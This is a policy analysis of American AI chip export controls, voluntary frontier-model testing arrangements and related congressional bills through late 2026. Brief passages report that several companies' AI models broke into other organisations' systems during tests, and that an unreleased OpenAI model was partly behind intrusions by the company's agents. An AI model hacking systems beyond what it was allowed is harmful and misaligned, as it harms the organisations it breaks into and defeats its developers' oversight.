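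A challenger could also question whether chips that stay in the United States for a few days of testing threaten national security as imports, but courts rarely second-guess a president's judgment on that under section 232. On balance, the tariff has a much better legal basis than the 15% share, mainly because it rests on a statute and a published text. Nvidia has as little reason to sue as it had in 2025.

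### Licences, shipments and China's own restrictions

BIS moved quickly once the rule was in place. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals. The request and approval figures come from confidential documents that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *The Commerce Department approved sales of AI chips to Chinese military firms*, a digest of reports in The New York Times and The Washington Post, Commerce had received requests for more than 3.4 million chips by 11 May and approved over 800,000, including nearly 580,000 from Nvidia. IBTimes UK's *'Potentially Telling'* puts the approvals at more than 850,000 Nvidia and AMD chips.

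Under the 50% cap, approving 580,000 H200s requires at least 1.16 million to have gone to American customers. Approving all 3.4 million requested chips would have required at least 6.8 million.

The administration had approved hundreds of thousands of chips by May 2026, but almost none had shipped by 14 July, when Kessler told the committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

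The main obstacle was Beijing, which required its own import permission and gave it case by case. It permitted the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each approved company had an American allowance of up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of that allowance outside the mainland. Hong Kong is a natural place for these chips because American export law treats it as part of China, so the American licence allows delivery there while the chips remain outside the mainland.

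*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a November Reuters report carried by CNA, cited two unnamed people as saying that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000. China's government did not comment, but the report attributes its reluctance to approve imports to worries about depending on American technology. Lutnick had given that dependence as a reason to sell the chips to China.

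The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. At $25,000 each, that would be about 96,000 chips. For 600,000 chips, the price would have been an implausibly low $4,000 each. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the stock as sold, other firms had brought it to Hong Kong, or the estimate is too high. If the tariff had applied to the full $2.4 billion, the government would have collected $600 million, and it probably collected less.

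Chinese demand was strong throughout. CNA reported that a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland by the end of October, three times the price a year earlier. It also reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that complies with the export limits, worth over $35 billion at list price. As with the H20 in 2024, the card's sale depends on limits that BIS can change, or bypass with a letter.

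### November 2026: Nvidia stops shipping

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason. The case-by-case policy remained formally in effect, and neither Nvidia nor Commerce said the shipments had stopped because licences were revoked.

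The announcement came during a scandal. Huang had resigned on 12 November after reports of an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American officials were investigating over the diversion of chips. Officials suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing has denied. Huang told Congress that he did not believe the allegation and that neither he nor Nvidia had broken the law. BIS had also just released its rule on remote access by Chinese companies, and Nvidia had hundreds of thousands of chips that China would not let in.

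Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, after Trump phoned into its meeting to argue for him. A day later, as Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist* reported, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to buy American technology. Nvidia does not appear to have announced a return to H200 sales by early December.

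The committee's documents raised doubts about the checks behind the licences. Some approved buyers were on a Pentagon list of companies with ties to the Chinese military, and New York Times reporters found the offices of two others empty. Commerce replied that its reviews had found little risk of diversion in each allocation, and Nvidia said the process had taken more than six months and imposed strict conditions.

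Members of Congress from both parties demanded explanations, and some backed bills to constrain BIS's licensing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Frustration mounts on Capitol Hill* (2026), Lutnick withdrew from a public hearing and then agreed to answer senators' questions in private on 17 December.

Trump has not ruled out further sales. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) notes that he suggested, around the time he met Xi on 19 November, that Nvidia might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years. In *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress*, Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese trade research institute, told the state newspaper Global Times that Washington eases its controls for a while, "then revokes the licenses". This describes the H20 in 2025 better than the H200 in 2026, when Beijing was responsible for much of the restriction and Nvidia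 stopped of its own accord. But a Chinese company that plans its data centres years ahead has good reason to expect the same of both chips.

### The affiliates rule: 42 days in force

Export controls other than the H20 and H200 licences also changed with the trade talks. On 29 September 2025 BIS brought in an interim final rule to stop companies on its Entity List from buying through subsidiaries. Until then, restrictions on a listed company did not automatically cover separate firms that it owned. The new rule extended them to any foreign firm at least 50% owned by listed companies. BIS added their stakes together, so a firm with one listed owner at 30% and another at 25% was covered. The rule also applied to owners on the bureau's list of military buyers and to certain targets of financial sanctions.

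Trump and Xi reached a trade truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025. BIS then suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November, after 42 days in force, although the risk of evasion it had cited in September had not changed. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) explains that China suspended its export restrictions on rare-earth minerals in exchange.

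The rule did not return when the year ended. The two governments had agreed in September 2026 to extend the truce to 10 January 2027, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026), and BIS extended the suspension to the same date. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) gives no reason for the extension and puts off considering the public comments on the original rule. Its background section misdates that rule to 20 September 2025, and Crowell & Moring repeats the mistake. The rule was published on 30 September.

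Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that the suspended rule will return automatically unless BIS acts again. The Diffusion Rule, by contrast, stayed without effect as long as BIS did nothing. A suspension with an end date gives the government something to trade at each round of talks, but companies must be ready to check their customers' ownership at a few weeks' notice. During the suspension, BIS has to name each subsidiary it wants to restrict.

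### Chip plants in China: from standing approval to annual licences

BIS also tightened one control in 2025 and then issued licences that softened its effect. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK hynix make a large part of their memory chips in China, and the October 2022 controls threatened to cut their Chinese plants off from American equipment. The Biden administration first gave the companies temporary permission and then, in October 2023, indefinite authorisation as validated end users.

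BIS announced the end of these authorisations on 29 August 2025 and published the change on 2 September, at 90 Fed. Reg. 42321. It removed Samsung, SK hynix and a former Intel plant in Dalian that SK hynix had bought, effective 31 December. TSMC also lost its approval for a plant in Nanjing. BIS called the authorisations a loophole because foreign companies could send equipment to their Chinese plants on terms that American companies did not have. It said it would license what the plants needed to keep running, but not equipment to expand them or upgrade their technology. It expected about 1,000 more licence applications a year.

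The government then replaced the authorisations with annual licences. Samsung and SK hynix had reportedly received approval by the end of December 2025 for the equipment they needed in 2026, and TSMC confirmed a similar licence for Nanjing on 1 January. The plants kept running, so the immediate effect on production was small. But the companies now have to seek permission every year for factories that take years to build and pay for, and the government can refuse by letting a licence lapse.

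## 2026: voluntary model testing in place of compulsory reporting

While BIS was rewriting its chip controls, the Trump administration also returned to policy on AI models. Between May and December 2026 it signed new testing agreements with developers, issued an executive order on frontier models, and signed a joint pledge with six companies. None of these requires developers to tell the government anything.

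### The testing agreements

The first voluntary agreements date from Biden's term. On 29 August 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would have access to each company's major new models before and after public release. It would also research ways to measure and reduce risks with the companies, and suggest safety improvements in collaboration with its British counterpart. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding, so a company could have withheld a model without breaking the law.

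NIST said the tests would build on Executive Order 14110 and on the voluntary commitments that leading developers had made to the Biden administration. When Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the agreements lost part of their policy background, but their legal status did not change because they had never had legal force.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI, the institute's successor, signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says CAISI had also "renegotiated" its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, identifies those partnerships as the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

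Under the new agreements, CAISI evaluates models before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* notes that developers may supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, testers learn little about whether it could. An attacker who tricks the model into ignoring its safeguards, or steals the weights and removes the safeguards, could use the model's full abilities.

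CAISI has since changed its name again. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the new name, which matches Trump's 29 September 2026 instruction that agencies say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The center's tasks still include voluntary agreements with developers.

### The order of 2 June 2026

The administration's first formal rules on frontier models came in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The administration had been ready to issue an order in late May and had invited leading AI executives to the White House, but it abruptly postponed the signing. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the earlier draft nearly identical to the order Trump signed on 2 June, so the delay probably changed little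 of substance.

Trump began the order by praising his administration for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had placed on AI developers. He then acknowledged that advanced AI brings new national security considerations, which had also been Biden's main reason for requiring reports. The rest of the order deals mostly with the danger of AI being used to break into computer systems.

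Much of it assigns work to agencies. They had 30 days to strengthen the defence of federal computer systems and, with industry, set up a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs. Trump also told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI for hacking.

Section 3 contains the provisions on frontier models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the Pentagon's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to do two things. The first was to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that designation, after consulting other officials. The second was to design a voluntary framework through which developers could:

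- ask the government whether a model under development meets the designation;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose the partners who get early access.

The order counts the 30 days back from when a developer first offers a model to selected organisations, so the government's access comes before theirs. Many accounts instead describe the period as a review before public release. Some developers give selected organisations early access to their strongest models so that these organisations can repair their own systems before attackers have similar tools. Fortune (2026) reported on the day of the signing that Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model to a small group that included technology companies and banks, and was adding 150 organisations.

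Section 3 of the order ends by stating that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. This prevents officials from using section 3 as authority for a licensing scheme, but it does not stop Congress or a later president from creating one under another power. The limit also does not mention compulsory reporting. Biden's order had required only reporting, and neither president claimed a power to block a release.

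Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, added that safety frameworks should continue to develop "through democratic institutions". Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the order with reservations.

### A framework that the public cannot read

The 60 days ran out on 1 August. On 4 August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House, and those present agreed to the framework. The administration decided not to publish the framework. Most public information about it comes from unnamed people and press reports, which Nolan (2026) gathered in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

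According to these accounts, the framework covers closed models that show state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. One person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined state-of-the-art capabilities or national security risks. Companies should submit models that are nearly ready for launch, and a mix of administration officials reviews them. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and the developer's own employees may face limits on using them.

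The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. The Diffusion Rule had also exempted published weights, but the omission is harder to justify in a process built around cyber capabilities. Publishing a model's weights does not change its ability to find and exploit software flaws, and it makes later safeguards impossible to enforce. Nolan points out that the exclusion also covers the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most, although their developers would be unlikely to submit them to an American agency anyway.

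On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and 27 other organisations asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The signatories ranged from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to Americans for Prosperity, whose sister foundation had opposed Biden's reporting duty. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but argued that the government had to disclose the standards, structure and operation of the process. They also warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models, and that Congress could not legislate well without seeing it.

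Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that also signed the letter, had gone further in August. He described a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. He has a good case on arbitrariness. Under Biden's order, developers could read the thresholds in the Federal Register, and BIS asked for public comment on its proposed rule. Developers now cannot tell from public documents whether their models are covered.

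The claim that the framework amounts to licensing is weaker, because a developer can decline to take part and still release its model. Declining would become harder if large customers began to insist on government-reviewed models, as smaller developers already fear. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected to the choice of agencies and wanted a civilian body to do the work publicly.

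No company or agency appears to have named a model that went through the framework by early December 2026. Companies may still have used it, since the benchmark is classified and the order provides for nondisclosure terms, but outsiders cannot tell whether the main federal process for reviewing frontier models has reviewed any. The public also does not know how the framework relates to CAISI's agreements. The order gives NIST, CAISI's parent, only a consulting role.

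### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. On 29 September Trump signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and five chief executives: Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

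Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD and the founder of Amazon also attended but did not sign. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but made no promise under the Accord. Meta and Nvidia signed the Accord but are not among the five developers whose testing agreements CAISI has announced.

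The signatories promised four layers of control. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Dates for the layers followed on 3 December, when the companies met administration officials, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

| Layer | Promise in September | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) in training and use, especially on cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep them from hacking | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
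| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the other layers and receive their reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

Oddly, the auditors are due to start a month before the minimum standards exist, and a board committee could meet to review compliance on the day those standards are due. The companies did not announce a date for a first audit.

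Each company also chooses its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Two auditors could apply different tests to similar models and both report that the controls were working. American accountants who audit listed companies face a similar conflict of interest because their clients pay them. Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect and discipline those accountants, but AI auditors hired under the Accord have no equivalent federal supervisor.

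The Accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms for the companies as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The signatories wrote that turning the steps into laws or regulations might make sense "over time", and that they would carry out the steps regardless.

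The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could still act against a company that broke its promise. It can pursue deceptive business practices, and it has long treated a company's failure to keep its public promises to consumers as deceptive. A case over the Accord would be difficult because the commission would have to show that the promise mattered to customers and that the company had broken it. Vague terms such as "robust" controls would make a breach hard to prove.

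Companies that keep their promises may face more immediate legal trouble than those that break them. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Defense Production Act offers an antitrust defence to companies that make voluntary agreements under its procedures, but the White House does not appear to have used those procedures.

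Crowell & Moring also notes that Biden brokered similar voluntary commitments in July and September 2023. Biden treated them as a first step and added compulsory reporting within months. Trump revoked the reporting duty, then returned to voluntary commitments.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. According to Crowell & Moring, its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

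The force has 120 days to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, and to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Counting from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, one day after the last of the companies' dates, so the force will have little time to examine how the companies kept their promises unless the companies finish early.

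According to the Czech news site iDNES.cz, Trump tasked the force with keeping the United States ahead in AI and has said that nobody can hold back the technology's development. The force has no known power to inspect developers or demand documents. Its members' agencies do have such powers, above all the FTC, which can compel companies to answer questions, but those powers come from statutes and do not depend on the force or the Accord.

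### Compulsory and voluntary disclosure compared

The new arrangements differ from the 2023 duty on every point that affects what the government can find out:

| | 2023 reporting duty | CAISI agreements | June 2026 framework | Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Any developer of a model above the compute threshold; any owner of a large cluster | Five developers | Developers that volunteer a covered model, reportedly only closed ones | Six signatories |
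| What the government learns | Training plans, security, control of weights, red-team results | Results of its own tests | Results of its own tests, mainly on cyber capabilities | Nothing it can insist on |
| When | Continuously, from the planning stage | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | No reports to the government required |
| Compulsion | Fine or prison under the Defense Production Act | None | None | None |
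| Who can end it | The president | Either side | The president, or a developer for its own models | Each signatory for itself |

Under the compute threshold, a developer could tell before training whether it had to report, and the rule applied regardless of the developer's relations with the White House. But the threshold was a crude measure of danger. A small model trained specially to find software flaws could have fallen below 10^26 operations and still been better at hacking than a larger one. The NSA's benchmark measures that ability directly, but only for cyber threats and only once a model exists to test. Biological and chemical weapons, among the main concerns of Biden's order, are left to CAISI's voluntary tests. No 2026 arrangement provides for the reporting of computing clusters.

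The government may now learn more about a model that a developer submits than it would have under the 2023 reporting duty. Companies would have reported the results of their own tests, which BIS had no means of checking. Government testers with access to the model can run their own tests. But the government loses information about everything around the model, such as how well the company protects its weights and what it plans to train next.

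The legal protection for what companies share has also changed. The Defense Production Act made compulsory filings confidential. The June order provides for confidentiality requirements but states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government. Enforceable protection therefore has to come from a separate agreement or from general law, such as the statute that makes it a crime for federal officials to leak trade secrets.

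Suppose a developer plans to train a large closed model from 1 March to 1 June 2027, use it internally over the summer, and give it to trusted partners on 1 October. Under the quarterly system that BIS proposed in 2024, the developer would have reported the plan on 15 October 2026, because training was due to start within six months. Under the June framework, the government would first see the model on 1 September 2027, more than ten months later, and only if the developer chose to submit it.

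In the months between, the developer's staff and its automated agents could be using a powerful model that no official had examined. The incidents of 2026 showed that this can be dangerous. Nolan notes that an unreleased OpenAI model was partly responsible for that summer's break-ins by the company's agents. The 2023 reporting duty was triggered by training rather than release, so it would have applied to such a model if it exceeded the threshold. Reporting would probably not have prevented the break-ins, because officials had no power to stop the model's use, but they would have known it existed.

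Because testing is voluntary, a company that feared what testers would find, or that had fallen out with the administration, could withhold its model. The five companies that let CAISI test their models want good relations with Washington, and in return the framework gives them a classified assessment they could not make themselves and a say in who gets early access. By late 2026 some states had passed laws requiring large developers to disclose safety plans and serious incidents, but these laws do not give federal testers access to models.

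A later president could revoke the June order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's, but that would not end the five CAISI agreements, which all began before the order. The 2024 agreements have already outlasted the compulsory reporting rule, partly because the companies had agreed to them and had no reason to lobby for their repeal. But because the agreements are voluntary, OpenAI or Anthropic could stop sharing its models at any time, without any government action.

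## What Congress and the states put into statute

Unlike an executive order or a voluntary agreement, a statutory duty normally lasts until the legislature ends it. By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted limits on AI chip exports or duties on developers of frontier models, although members of both parties had introduced bills to do both. California, New York and Illinois had enacted duties on developers.

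### The chip bills in Congress

Five bills came closest to fixing chip controls in federal law:

| Bill | What it would require or allow | Votes | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Chip makers certify that American buyers come first | Senate passed it within its defence bill, October 2025 | Dropped from the final bill in December 2025 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; limits on remote access | House committee, 42–2, January 2026 | Cleared for the 2027 defence bill |
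| Chip Security Act | Tracking of exported AI chips | Passed by a House committee, March 2026 | Cleared for the 2027 defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Tighter limits on foreign sales of chip-making tools to China | None on the floor of either chamber | Cleared for the 2027 defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Commerce may license remote use of controlled chips | House, 369–22, January 2026 | In a Senate committee |

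Most of them depended on the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. Few bills get their own debate and vote in the Senate, but Congress has enacted a defence bill for 65 consecutive years, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). Sponsors therefore try to attach their measures to it, and opponents try to remove them when the leaders of the two chambers settle the final text, mostly in private.

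This is how the GAIN AI Act failed. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wanted to amend ECRA so that anyone applying to export advanced chips had to make four certifications, which Mondaq's *"America First" For AI Chips* lists:

- the applicant had offered American buyers the chips first;
- it had no backlog of American orders and did not expect the export to create one;
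- it was not giving foreign customers better prices or terms;
- foreign buyers would not use the chips to compete with Americans outside their own home market.

Supporters argued that every advanced chip sold abroad was one that American researchers could not use. Opponents doubted there was a shortage and warned that tight controls would push foreign buyers towards Chinese suppliers. The Senate included the act in the defence bill it passed on 9 October 2025. The House bill had no similar provision, because a proposal from Representatives John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi never reached a floor vote.

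Nvidia then led a lobbying campaign to remove the measure, with White House support, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The negotiators removed it, and the Senate approved the final bill 77–20 in December, according to TRT World's *US Senate approves $901B defence bill*. A month later BIS included a similar condition in its licensing rule for the H200, requiring exporters to certify that their sales to China will not delay American orders. Chip makers were left with part of the duty Nvidia had opposed, but BIS can withdraw it by publishing another rule.

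Banks and Warren returned in 2026 with the AI OVERWATCH Act, which works differently in its House and Senate versions. Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, explains that the House bill as introduced would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain licences. Congress could then block a licence by enacting a joint resolution.

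That power is limited because, under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress cannot overturn an executive decision without passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president, who can veto it. Congress already has this kind of review over arms sales. In July 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override him. The House bill would mainly give Congress early warning, which it lacks now because ECRA keeps licence information confidential.

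The version in the defence negotiations, as Eastland describes it, is stricter and would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. If Trump signed it at the end of December 2026, the minimum period would end in June 2028, about seven months before his term does. He has repeatedly said that China should not have these chips, so for that period the ban would mostly hold the administration to its stated policy. The administration did change its policy on the H200, but that chip is a generation older and appears to fall outside the ban.

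The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that this time the White House added provisions on Chinese access to American chips through overseas data centres rather than simply opposing the bill, though it had not endorsed the measure.

The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, targets smuggling. Commerce would have to require that advanced chips sent abroad carry a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism. Manufacturers would also have to report credible information about diverted chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Early in the week that negotiators cleared the bill, Nvidia announced that it would require specialist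 cloud companies outside the United States to use its own software, which can show a chip's location for government audits. The announcement weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, at least for customers who cooperate, which smugglers will not do.

The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, then impose controls on those countries' companies if the talks did not produce matching controls. An earlier draft would have banned companies such as the Dutch firm ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China. Negotiators softened the ban to a permission requirement, which gives part of the decision back to officials.

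Accounts conflict on how far the three bills had got in the autumn. On 11 November the Korea Times reported that the Senate version of the defence bill already contained all three. But that bill never reached the Senate floor. A motion to begin debate failed 50–46 on 14 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. On 23 November Kasanmascheff reported that the chip ban was in a proposed Senate amendment, and found nothing comparable in the bill the House passed 219–206 in July.

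The outcome was less uncertain after 3 December, when Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last negotiator to agree to include the bills. Eastland's sources said the bills had changed little. Negotiators still had to release the final text, and both houses had to pass it.

The timing owed a good deal to the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, which sponsors cited in their appeals, and to the November elections. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and any bill the old one has not passed will lapse. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would lapse unless the House acts on it. The bill would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that their information helped BIS collect,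 according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

### What BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act implies

The Remote Access Security Act had the widest support in votes but stalled in the Senate. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51–0 on 9 April 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *Remote Access Security Act*, and the full House passed it 369–22 on 12 January 2026. Senator Dave McCormick had introduced a Senate version on 17 December 2025. Both went to the Senate Banking Committee, which does not appear to have voted on either.

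The bill, as quoted by Baker McKenzie, would amend ECRA to allow but not require Commerce to apply export controls to remote use of an item if that use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. Its sponsor, Representative Mike Lawler, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that under existing law "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items".

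BIS supported the bill but restricted remote access in November 2026 without it. A court could treat that support as a sign that BIS doubted its own authority. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected the Food and Drug Administration's attempt to regulate tobacco, partly because the agency had told Congress for decades that it had no such authority and Congress had passed tobacco laws on that understanding.

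The parallel is imperfect because Congress has not passed any law on the assumption that BIS cannot reach cloud computing, and courts usually give little weight to a bill that passed only one chamber. Agencies also support bills to remove doubt about powers they think they probably have. BIS can also point to ECRA's text, under which a change in an item's end use within a foreign country is a transfer that BIS may control. According to WilmerHale, BIS relies on this idea when a data centre that already owns its chips begins to serve restricted customers.

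BIS's support for the bill therefore weakens its legal position but does not settle the question. The position is weakest if BIS tries to control the rental of computing power as a service, which it had earlier said was outside its regulations. It is stronger if BIS requires a licence for new chips shipped to a data centre whose customers the seller knows about. The remote-access provisions in the AI OVERWATCH Act could settle the question for future cases if Congress enacts them.

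### A statute that kept expiring

Most of the Defense Production Act has had an expiry date since 1950, and Congress has renewed it at least 53 times, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A 2018 renewal extended the powers to 30 September 2025, and Congress then let them lapse during a government shutdown.

Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the only provisions exempt from expiry, at sections 4514, 4557, 4558 and 4565 of title 50 of the U.S. Code. The survey power that supported Biden's reporting duty, section 4555, is not among them. It has since had three renewals:

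| Expiry date | Law that renewed the powers | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Funding law signed on 12 November 2025 | 30 January 2026 |
| 30 January 2026 | Defence act for 2026, December 2025 | 30 September 2026 |
| 30 September 2026 | Funding law signed on 2 September 2026 | 11 December 2026 |

The first renewal came about six weeks late. The law firm Haynes Boone advised that during the lapse agencies could carry out existing contracts with the act's priority ratings but could not issue new ones. Had Trump kept Biden's order, BIS would likewise probably have been unable to compel AI developers to answer a new survey between 1 October and 12 November 2025.

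Congress let the powers lapse, but not because it opposed them. They were attached to spending bills, so a dispute about spending could end them. The September 2026 funding law passed the Senate 90–6 and the House 370–48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Its section on the act only replaces one date with another (Congressional Record, 2026).

The House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 on 15 April 2026 for a bill that would renew the powers for longer, to 30 September 2031. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would also let a president use the act's power to put government orders first only during a declared emergency or disaster. It had no Senate counterpart by August. In June the House Rules Committee (2026) published a proposed amendment to the defence bill that contained similar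 limits. In early December the survey power was days from expiring again.

The permanent provisions fit the policy of 2026 better than the policy of 2023. Section 4558 allows voluntary agreements that protect companies from antitrust suits. The Conference Board, a business research group, lists these agreements in the same part of the act as the power to order industry assessments, but only the power to make agreements is permanent. A president can therefore rely on the act indefinitely to seek voluntary cooperation from companies, but can compel them to report only if Congress keeps renewing it.

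### A statute that leaves the choice to officials

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) has no expiry date, but it does not require any particular control on AI chips. Under the act, the president "shall control" exports, re-exports and transfers of items under American jurisdiction. The Commerce Department must keep a list of controlled items and a list of foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security, and it must require licences. An administration that stopped controlling exports altogether would violate these duties.

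But Congress left it to officials to decide which items go on the list, which destinations require a licence, and when to grant one. The act does not mention AI chips, a TPP limit or a presumption of denial. BIS could therefore add the worldwide licensing system in January 2025, stop enforcing it in May, and loosen the policy on the H200 in January 2026, all without a change to the statute.

The nearest thing to a fixed minimum is the rule on "emerging and foundational technologies". Commerce must normally require a licence to send such a technology to any country under an American arms embargo, including China, but only after officials have identified it as essential to national security. "Technology" here means the information needed to develop or produce something, so the rule does not cover finished chips.

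The history of ECRA's predecessor suggests that a statute's expiry can matter little. The Export Administration Act of 1979 lapsed in 1994 and, after a short revival, again in August 2001. For the next 17 years presidents kept its regulations in force by declaring a national emergency and renewing the declaration every year. The controls survived because every president in that period wanted them, and companies with licences and compliance staff also had reason to want continuity. By contrast, AI developers' reporting duty ended the day it lost presidential support, although its statute was still in force.

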